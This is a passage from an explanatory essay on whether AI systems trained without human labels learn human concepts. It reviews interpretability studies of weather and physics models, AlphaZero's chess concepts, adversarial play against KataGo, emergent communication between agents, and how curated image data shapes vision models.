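Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. Sea ice follows the seasons, as does much in the atmosphere, so these features may not show that GraphCast has learned about ice. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that they have shown only a correlation. A version of GraphCast with random weights also had features with daily and yearly rhythms, though these mostly marked particular regions of the globe. Some features of the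 trained model followed the grid of points on which GraphCast does its calculations, which is not part of the weather.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a less neat match between features and cyclones in a larger study, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They followed 205 cyclones and trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. Each autoencoder had a leading feature for cyclone position, but the feature differed between autoencoders, and its typical score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Information about position was spread over the equivalent of about 18 features, and information about the pressure pattern over about 60. The leading feature was also weak and patchy early in Hurricane Dorian's life, before the storm was well organised.

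In GraphCast's deeper layers, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. The model seems to represent first where a storm is and then where it will be, which is roughly what a forecaster would want to know.

### Adding and removing vortices

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, from sound waves to exploding stars. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in it, although the inheritance argument gives no reason to expect any.

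Researchers averaged Walrus's internal activity over simulations in which a fluid formed vortices, then subtracted the average for smooth flows. Subtracting this difference from Walrus's activity during a new simulation made the vortices fade, and adding it during a smooth flow made vortices form. They used the same method to find directions in Walrus's activity for diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and for the speed at which a simulation unfolds. They report that directions found in one physical system also changed the behaviour of others.

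Fear and colleagues don't know whether Walrus simulates a physically valid disturbance that grows into a vortex or just makes the output look more like a vortex. Like a probe, their method finds only the concepts researchers choose to look for.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (*Sparse probes and murky physics*, 2026) searched Walrus without choosing the concepts in advance and found much less order. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on a middle layer and compared the features with enstrophy, a measure of the total swirling in a fluid. The best feature's total activity had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about a tenth of the features had correlations above what chance would explain, so a correlation with enstrophy doesn't single out a feature. The features could also become active in completely different places from one time step to the next, even around whorls of similar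 shape.

These results are compatible. Fear and colleagues used Walrus's last processing block, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used a middle one. A vortex could also have a clear direction in the network's activity even if the autoencoder divides it among many features. Researchers who look for vortices in Walrus's activity can probably find them, but they have little evidence about what else the model represents.

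### When the human variables appear

Models are more likely to recover human variables when their internal description has to be short. But this limits how many variables a model uses more than it determines which ones. The four numbers found for the double pendulum could be almost any mixture of the usual variables, and SciNet needed the assumption that its variables change steadily to arrive at the angles seen from the Sun. GraphCast uses 512 numbers for each point on its grid, so the pressure toward a short description barely applies to it.

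A second condition is that several tasks share the description. If one task depends only on the angle of the upper arm and another only on the speed of the lower one, a network benefits from representing the two separately. The transformer in the orbit experiment was trained only to predict positions, so it had no other task that required a force. Walrus was trained to predict many kinds of system, and its vortex direction carried over to some of them. That fits the idea, but it doesn't show that the varied training caused the transfer.

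The clearest improvements come from structure that designers put in. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on orbits to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. The forecasts improved, even though the models didn't use the angular momentum output to make them. In a separate experiment on pendulum videos, the researchers replaced a network's learned predictions with equations of motion whose details the network had to learn. Over 20 seconds, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle fell from about 50° to 13°, though this version had also learned from the true accelerations.

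Christou and colleagues knew which quantity is constant in an orbit and what form a pendulum's equations take. The designers of a vault predictor would have no such equations for a burglary. They could still limit the predictor's memory, as Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did with the planets, but that would probably make it somewhat less accurate, and they couldn't be sure it would learn the variables they wanted to ask about.

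## Do game programs trained without human games learn human strategic concepts?

The orbit experiments tested for one known force law. Chess and Go players have developed many strategic concepts over centuries. A program trained without human games can now beat the best players, and any human concepts it has learned can't have been copied from people.

### Learning from the rules alone

According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, imitated 100,000 games by top amateurs before playing against themselves. Their successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the imitation and started with the rules of Go and random moves. AlphaZero applies the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

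AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a prediction of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, searching before each move.
2. The network learns to predict which moves the search favoured and who won.
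3. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

None of these steps rewards the program for playing like a human. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes AlphaZero as an ideal independent test for this reason.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human concepts in the network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated functions score how freely the pieces can move (mobility) or how exposed the king is (king safety). The researchers took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves.

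They trained a separate probe for each concept on each of the network's 20 layers, at many points during the network's million training steps. A score of 1 meant that the probe was always right, and a score of 0 meant that it did no better than guessing. As controls, they trained probes on the raw position and on a network with random weights.

Probes predicted many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, then improved rapidly. By 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and were more accurate in deeper layers. The network therefore represents something about what the opponent could do next, as well as where the pieces stand.

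The probes could not read some concepts well at any layer. In a longer preprint of the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) note that a disproportionate number of these concepts involve pawns, such as how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be a limitation of the probes. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and the researchers kept each probe simple by restricting it to a few of them. Such a probe will do poorly on anything spread over many squares, as pawns usually are.

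Probes for some concepts, such as Stockfish's evaluation of threats, also worked best in the early layers and much worse in the later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. When McGrath and colleagues split the later layers' activity into components without choosing the concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the components. They conclude that their list of human concepts mainly describes the earlier layers. People therefore understand least about the layers closest to AlphaZero's choice of move.

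### Does the network use these concepts?

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts alone, to find out which concepts matter for it. They began with the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After AlphaZero had trained for about 128,000 steps, the weights that best predicted its evaluations were close to the values that chess books give the pieces.

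They then used broader concepts. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, was important early in training. King safety, threats and mobility became much more important only after about 32,000 steps. Before seeing the other results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and saw a similar order. He thought that the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it had a better grasp of material, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

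These results are correlations, so the network might be tracking something that usually goes along with king safety. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of Go-playing language models, describes earlier work in which researchers used the internal activity of Go networks to predict which technical terms human commentators would mention. As with other probe results, the Go networks may not use those concepts to choose their moves.

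The positions in the probing experiments also came from human games. Human concepts were developed to describe such positions, so the probes might do worse on positions AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself.

One set of errors shows that a probe can find a concept close to the human one but not identical to it. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a capture in the middle of an exchange because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to take the capture into account and therefore evaluates the position differently.

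### Two histories of the opening

If the game determines the order in which players discover things, AlphaZero's training might repeat the history of human chess. McGrath and colleagues compared the variety of White's first moves in both, measured in bits. Playing each of the 20 legal first moves equally often gives log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and always playing the same move gives 0.

The entropy of AlphaZero's first move fell during training from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86, equivalent to choosing equally among about seven moves. In human games it rose over time. Recorded games from 1400 to 1800 have only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone moved the pawn in front of the king. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to about four moves. The researchers note that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records mostly show experts, while AlphaZero's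 history includes its time as a beginner.

AlphaZero's preferences also differ from one training run to the next. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Many players now consider them equally good, but for a long time they thought the knight move, the Berlin Defence, was slightly worse. The table shows how much probability four separately trained networks gave to each reply.

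| Training run | Pawn to a6 | Knight to f6 (Berlin Defence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

Each network strongly favoured one reply, but not all networks favoured the same one. The probing results, by contrast, were very similar across two training runs. Chess seems to lead learners to the same broad concepts, but they can develop different habits when two moves are about equally good.

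### Why ladders came late

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what Go players know. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program reached superhuman strength starting from random play. According to lecture slides on the paper from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college (2024), it learned common joseki, the standard corner sequences, as well as strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

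But it was slow to understand ladders, which are among the first things human players learn. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a few stones, and the other keeps extending them by one stone to escape. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where they are captured, or a friendly stone, which saves them. A beginner can follow the diagonal and see how it will end. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* says the program had difficulty because it could not extrapolate a pattern in this way.

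The network's design probably contributed. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about one corner takes many layers to reach the opposite corner. McGrath and colleagues mention the same limitation for a bishop's long diagonal moves in chess. Joseki suit such a network well because they are local and come up in nearly every game.

AlphaGo Zero became very strong even though it learned ladders late. DeepMind (2017) reports that after 40 days of training it outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The program did eventually learn ladders, as people do, which supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. But a concept that is simple for people can be difficult for a network, so a developer can't assume that a predictor will learn the simplest human concepts first.

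### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All of this work starts from concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything new. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the network's activity spanned for each set. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into separate outputs, the activity spanned 7,857 directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's games apparently involve patterns that rarely or never occur in human ones.

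To find individual concepts, the researchers chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move. For each position they took the continuation that the search preferred and several that it considered worse. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity such that

v · z⁺ is higher than v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ is the activity during the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity during a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. A direction like this represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't. (They also searched for things that a plan avoids, by reversing the condition.)

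Most of these directions were not useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

The researchers tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions in which the concept guided AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In some cases the student learned in 50 passes through a small set of examples what would have taken at least 10,000 steps of self-play. Selecting students and concepts in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

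The second filter tested whether each remaining concept, represented as a direction in AlphaZero's activity, was new to human games. The researchers tried to reconstruct that direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activity on human games, and again from those in its activity on its own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's own games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

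The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to solve the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

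| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king slightly, but enough that White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

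### How much did the grandmasters learn?

The scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although the researchers had made this kind of comparison for the student networks. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

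Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. With the larger error, the improvement would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker.

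It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the example puzzles for one concept have in common, and they could describe that concept only roughly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing more directly whether a person has grasped a machine's concept, by asking them to predict whether it applies to new positions. A grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move for a different reason could fail this test.

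The filters also limit what we can learn from the study about AlphaZero as a whole. They keep the concepts most likely to be teachable, so we can infer little about the removed concepts from the success of the teaching. Many of the 97.6% of directions that were removed represented familiar ideas or applied to only a single position. But the filters would also have removed any concept too complicated for the student to learn from a few examples, and the method could not have found a concept that AlphaZero doesn't represent as a direction.

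Even the concepts that passed might be easier for the student to learn than for people, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same architecture and much of the same training. A developer who used a weaker copy of a vault predictor to choose which concepts to explain would have the same problem, because the copy could easily learn things that no person can.

### A group that a human could save

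A program may play strongly and still lack an important human concept. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent led KataGo into forming a group of stones in a closed loop, then captured the group, which a human player could easily have saved.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs struggle to judge the safety of groups that form a loop, which are normally very rare. Players capture a group by filling all the empty points next to it. As a made-up example, suppose a network estimates a group's safety by passing a running count of these points from stone to stone. The count is right for a chain with two ends, but in a loop it can travel all the way round and include the same points again, so a group with four empty points left appears to have eight.

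In ordinary games, a faulty concept like this gives the same answers as the correct one. Self-play rarely produces the rings that would reveal the difference, so training is unlikely to correct it. For the same reason, a developer has difficulty telling the direct translator from the human simulator. People avoid the error because they can go back to the rule and count the points one by one.

The opponent had not mastered Go or learned the correct concept itself. An expert player on the research team found that it sometimes missed its chance and let KataGo rescue the group, possibly because it also misjudged loops. The result dates from 2022, and later programs may be harder to beat in this way. Still, it shows that a program can play millions of games against itself and achieve a superhuman record without learning a concept of a safe group that holds in every case.

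*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines another chess program, which has a broader weakness. This network has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search, but it plays nearer amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The rules for moving the pieces hardly change, so someone who understood king safety in general should not lose so much strength. But this network learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than self-play, so AlphaZero might do better.

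*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. It builds on earlier evidence that the engine's network looks ahead to future moves internally, even without the separate search procedure. Human players also think ahead. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned estimates of which moves are likely can override its look-ahead. A probe could therefore find the right continuation inside the network while the network outputs a different move.

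### What the board already supplies

AlphaZero learned concepts such as king safety and mobility without being given them, but it built them from objects that its designers had already separated. Its input includes twelve grids of 64 squares, each marking the positions of one type of piece on one side, and the rules define capture, check and victory. The SmartVault's camera predictor receives only pixels, so it has to find the objects itself.

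Some Go programs receive even more help. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses an output of KataGo that estimates which player will control each point on the board, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. Finding a concept of territory in KataGo would therefore be little evidence of what self-play alone produces. Leela Zero, another Go program, has no such output, so researchers have to get the estimate by playing out the position many times and averaging the results.

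A network can sometimes learn to represent the board without being given it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen in which a network trained only on written lists of chess moves represented the board and used that representation to choose its moves. But the lists name squares and pieces, so they provide far more structure than video does.

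Chess players and AlphaZero also share the same available moves and the same goal. Yudkowsky expected an AI system's concepts to match ours less well when they concern what a thing allows an agent to do. "Threat" is such a concept, and AlphaZero seems to have something close to it. That is some evidence against his view, but chess is the most favourable case for agreement, because a threat to capture the queen means the same to anyone trying to win under the same rules. The camera predictor has no opponent and isn't trying to keep anything. The concept of a threat to the diamond would be useful to it only if threats helped it predict the footage.

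## Do agents that invent their own signals talk about what people would talk about?

Some human concepts may exist because they help people tell each other things. If so, two networks that have to communicate might develop similar concepts without seeing any human language. Models that don't communicate, such as AlphaZero or a network that predicts camera footage, might never develop them.

Researchers study this with referential games. One network, the sender, sees a target picture and sends one or more symbols. Another network, the receiver, sees the target among other pictures and has to pick it out. Both get a reward if the receiver succeeds. The symbols have no meaning at first and nobody tells the networks how to use them, so how the networks come to use them shows which distinctions helped them win. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026), a study of bee-like agents,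 traces such games to the philosopher David Lewis, who described the underlying signalling problem in 1969. Most of the basic results with neural networks date from 2017 to 2020, and the networks were tiny by current standards.

### Signals that also work on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained a sender and receiver on photographs of 463 kinds of thing. In each round both networks saw the same two photographs, always of different kinds, and the sender chose one of 100 symbols to tell the receiver which photograph to pick. The pair learned to succeed essentially every time. The symbols did not seem to stand for kinds of thing, such as beavers or bayonets, because the networks still succeeded 95% of the time when the photographs were replaced with random noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

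In a harder version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, such as two different beavers, so they could not rely on the details of a single picture. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, and the networks from the best run still scored 87% when tested on noise.

A signal can work on both beavers and noise if it compares the two pictures instead of naming what they show. For example, a symbol might mean "the brighter one". Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns when the sender had only two symbols, far too few to name 463 kinds of thing.

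The networks could have had concepts of objects and still succeeded on noise. Two people who know what a beaver is could also play the game with noise, by saying "the one with the dark corner". The networks' internal activity is better evidence. By the end of training, the similarities between pictures were almost the same in the sender and receiver (a correlation of 0.98), but they had a correlation of only 0.33 with the similarities in the vision network that supplied their input. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 in the vision network to −0.27 in the sender, while that of a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The vision network had learned from human labels, so its output already reflected human categories, and playing the game moved the sender and receiver away from them.

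The game was also very easy, since the receiver only had to choose between two pictures. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) made it harder and removed the human labels. Its networks learned to process images from scratch, using 1.3 million photographs. The receiver got a single symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048 and had to find the target among 128 pictures. In one version both networks saw the same target picture, and in the other each saw its own randomly cropped, recoloured or blurred copy during training.

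| Training | New photographs of familiar kinds | Photographs of new kinds | Noise (chance is 0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Separately altered copies | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

The networks that saw identical pictures won more often, but partly by using low-level details that people would not mention, much as vision networks use non-robust features. Altering the copies that the networks saw made those details unreliable. The networks then failed completely when the pictures were noise, and their symbols partly matched recognisable categories. The symbols also worked for new kinds of thing, such as eucalyptus and drawers. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, although the researchers had chosen alterations that leave an object recognisable to people. A developer who picked the pair of networks with the higher accuracy would have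 got the less human signals.

### Signals made of parts

Someone who has never seen a blue circle can still describe one, because "blue" and "circle" each contribute their own meaning. Linguists call this compositionality. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested for it with 64 simple objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or solid. One network saw an object, and another had to find out two of its attributes, such as shape and colour, by asking two questions.

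| Symbols available | Answerer's memory | Success on familiar objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 for questions, 64 for answers | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 for questions, 4 for answers | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code, which failed for any object that had not been given one. With twelve, it could have used one symbol for each colour, shape and style, but the networks instead used the two answers jointly, so the second meant nothing without the first. Human-like structure appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory. It then could not tell the first round from the second, so it could not give a symbol a different meaning in each. One question came to mean "what shape?" and another "what colour?", and the answers for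 a red square were "2" and "4".

Kottur and colleagues concluded that such structure does not arise without restrictions. But their world was very small, and Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) warn in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* that networks in a small world can succeed with rote codes. In the 2020 study's game, the receiver had to reconstruct an object's attributes from the message. When there were enough combinations of attributes, the networks communicated almost perfectly about combinations they had not been trained on.

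Surprisingly, they often did so without compositional messages. One of the researchers' measures checks whether each position in a message is about a single attribute. For each position, it is

(information about the best-matched attribute − information about the second-best) ÷ total information in that position,

averaged over the positions, so a perfectly tidy language scores 1. In one setting, languages that worked for over 98% of new combinations scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. Across 141 settings, compositionality and success on new combinations had a significant correlation in only four, which is about what chance would produce with three measures.

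In one of the tidier languages, messages had three symbols and described two attributes. When the researchers scrambled all but the third symbol, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. With only the second symbol intact, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time. The first symbol was nearly useless alone, but adding it to either of the others resolved the remaining ambiguity and raised the score for the corresponding attribute to 100%. A dictionary that defined each symbol separately would get most of this language right but miss what the first symbol does.

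The researchers supplied every object as a list of attributes, such as colour and shape, so these experiments show how networks encode in their signals the human concepts they were given. The experiments can't show whether networks would have chosen those concepts themselves.

### Pressures that make signals more human

People tend to use short words for common things. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the reverse in a game with 1,000 meanings, some far more common than others. The sender used its longest messages for the most common meanings. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, and their average length, weighted by how often each meaning came up, was 29.4. English words average 3.68 letters.

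Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and they cost the sender nothing. When the researchers made training minimise

error + 0.5 × message length,

the average fell to 7.2 and common meanings got shorter messages. With much larger penalties, the networks failed to learn to communicate at all. The paper cites experiments in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

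New learners may learn compositional signals more easily. In the 2020 study, Chaabouni and colleagues kept trained senders fixed and gave them new receivers. The more compositional the language, the faster the new receivers learned it. The correlation was up to 0.87, but only about 0.35 for receivers with a different architecture. But *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) reports hand-made, non-compositional codes that networks learned equally fast or faster, and suggests that researchers' interest in compositionality may be a human-centred bias.

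A larger population also makes it harder for one sender and one receiver to settle on a private code, as *ELCC* (2024), a collection of invented languages, points out. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues had different vision networks communicate with one another. The networks developed a shared code that newcomers learned easily, and the researchers found some evidence that it captured high-level properties of objects. But these networks had been trained on images before the game began. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that this is usual in the field, which makes it hard to learn how communication affects what networks perceive. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) also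 studies populations, using agents that refer to objects in a shared scene.

People have limited memory, put effort into communicating and need to teach newcomers, but a predictor trained on camera data need not have these constraints. In these experiments, the constraints mostly affected the form of the messages. The altered pictures in Dessì and colleagues' game had more effect on what the messages were about.

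Agents can communicate successfully without sharing meanings. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) investigates this problem in agents that learned to communicate in separate environments. Suppose the only blue object in every training scene is also the only round one. The sender could use a symbol to mean "blue" while the receiver takes it to mean "round", and they wouldn't fail until they met a blue square.

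Much recent work uses language models as the agents, including *GlossoGen* (2026) and *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026). Language models can also exchange internal states instead of words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen and LLaMA models, training the receiving model to respond much as it would to a written plan. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys many similar systems. All of these models learned from human text before they began to communicate, so these studies can't show which concepts networks would develop without human text.

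### Translating the signals

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein tried to translate the messages of networks that had learned to communicate in lists of numbers. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. Nobody has a set of the cars' messages paired with English equivalents, so the researchers matched messages by the beliefs they produce. A machine message z and a human phrase z′ mean the same thing if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation x. The difference between them is

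D = sum over x of p(x | z) × log [p(x | z) ÷ p(x | z′)],

averaged over the contexts in which the listener might hear them. The translator picks the phrase with the smallest D.

Suppose a car's message would make a listener 90% sure that the car is north of the crossing, with a 10% chance that it is south. If the phrase "at the top" would lead the listener to believe 80% north and 20% south, D is about 0.04. If "going left" would leave the listener at 50% for each, D is about 0.37. The translation is "at the top" because its D is smaller.

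Andreas and colleagues deliberately matched beliefs rather than actions. Suppose there are three shapes, a large hexagon, a small octagon and a large triangle, and a listener who has words only for "many sides" and "few sides" must pull a lever marked with the right shape's size. To get the listener to pull the right lever for the hexagon, a translator would have to say "few sides", which is false. "Many sides" is true but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. Someone who wants to know what a predictor represents needs the true translation. Andreas and colleagues also proved that translating by beliefs lowers a sensible listener's expected reward by at most √(2D), when rewards run from 0 to 1.

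The method worked well for naming colours but much less well for driving. In one test, a simulated human listener received a translated message and had to choose which of two situations the car had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 77% of the time with messages from people, and two machines that shared a code reached 85%.

The method needs a record of people playing the same game. For driving, that record covered nearly 400 games. The method can choose only from phrases in the record, and it works best if some people used the machine's strategy. It also needs a way to generate possible situations and work out how likely each message is in them. If a vault predictor represented a theft that no one had ever thought of, the record would contain no phrase for it, and the closest match might well be "the diamond is there". A large D would be a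 warning, but developers could calculate it only if they had included such thefts among the possible situations.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) avoided the need for human players by training a translator on invented messages and, separately, on English captions. The translations' average score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap in wording, was between 6 and 9 depending on the game, compared with 0.07 for random messages. They usually got the main objects right but missed finer details. The messages that translated well also varied from one training run to the next, which suggests that each pair of networks had developed its own way of describing the pictures. The vision networks had again learned from human labels, which may partly explain why the translations got the main objects right.

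## How much human choice is already in "raw" data?

The vision networks in several of the signalling games had learned from human labels. Removing the labels would still have left some human influence, because people took the photographs. They photograph what interests them, usually put it near the middle of the frame, and delete the shots that missed. Even without labels, a network trained on these photographs gets far more pictures of dogs than of the undersides of tables.

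People also decide where a video starts and stops. V-JEPA, which did well on some tests with impossible events, was originally trained on three video collections. Garrido and colleagues describe one, Kinetics, as about 650,000 clips of around ten seconds, each showing one of 710 kinds of action, such as kayaking or ironing. Another contains about 200,000 shorter clips in categories like "Throwing something". V-JEPA was not given the category names, but people had used them to decide which clips to include.

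If choices like these explain why networks trained without text develop human concepts, the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis is weaker than it looks. The dimensions that recur across vision models, for example, might partly reflect what people like to photograph.

### From a phone camera to a training batch

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training data in enough detail to follow one picture, say of somebody's pet rabbit, from start to finish.

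1. The owner crouches, waits until the rabbit faces the phone, and keeps the best of several shots.
2. The owner posts it publicly on Instagram.
3. Instagram moderates its content to keep out harmful pictures. The researchers start with about 17 billion of the pictures that remain.
4. They sort these into groups of similar pictures, using DINOv2 to measure similarity, and sample the groups so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. This leaves 1.689 billion pictures.
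5. They build another set by searching the 17 billion for pictures that resemble those in selected "seed" datasets. If a seed dataset contains rabbits, the pet has a second way in.
6. They add public research collections, including ImageNet, whose pictures people had gathered to illustrate a list of nouns.
7. They reserve 10% of the training batches for ImageNet pictures alone.
8. The training program cuts two large and eight small crops from each picture, and the network learns to describe them consistently.

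Because about a tenth of the main phase of training was reserved for ImageNet, its pictures were repeated far more often than those from Instagram. That phase used a million batches of 4,096 pictures, so each of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures came up about 320 times, while each of the 1.689 billion pictures from Instagram came up about twice at most.

DINOv2's developers relied on labelled collections even more directly. *DINOv2* (2023) describes how they took 1.2 billion pictures from the web and assembled a training set of 142 million by looking for close matches to pictures in several curated datasets. For large curated datasets, they typically retrieved four matches per picture. DINOv2's features for outlines and its success with visual anagrams therefore came from training on pictures that were unlabelled but far from random.

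The practice continues in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), which reports cutting 2 billion web images to 161 million. About 143 million of those came from searches that used DINOv2 to measure similarity, so the choices behind DINOv2's training set now affect which images later networks learn from.

To train the video model V-JEPA 2, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) selected scenes from a YouTube collection to match four smaller datasets of human activities, including Kinetics. They also set by hand how often to draw from each source. Kinetics, with 614 hours of video, supplied 18.8% of the training samples, the same share as the YouTube collection, which had more than a million hours before filtering. Still images from ImageNet supplied another 25%.

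### How much difference does the selection make?

Siméoni and colleagues trained a network on the pictures chosen by each of the two selection methods, and another on all 17 billion unfiltered pictures, each for a shorter time than usual. The table gives the networks' scores out of 100.

| Training pictures | Everyday objects (ImageNet) | Plant and animal species (iNaturalist) | Paris landmarks |
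|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced groups | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to seed datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

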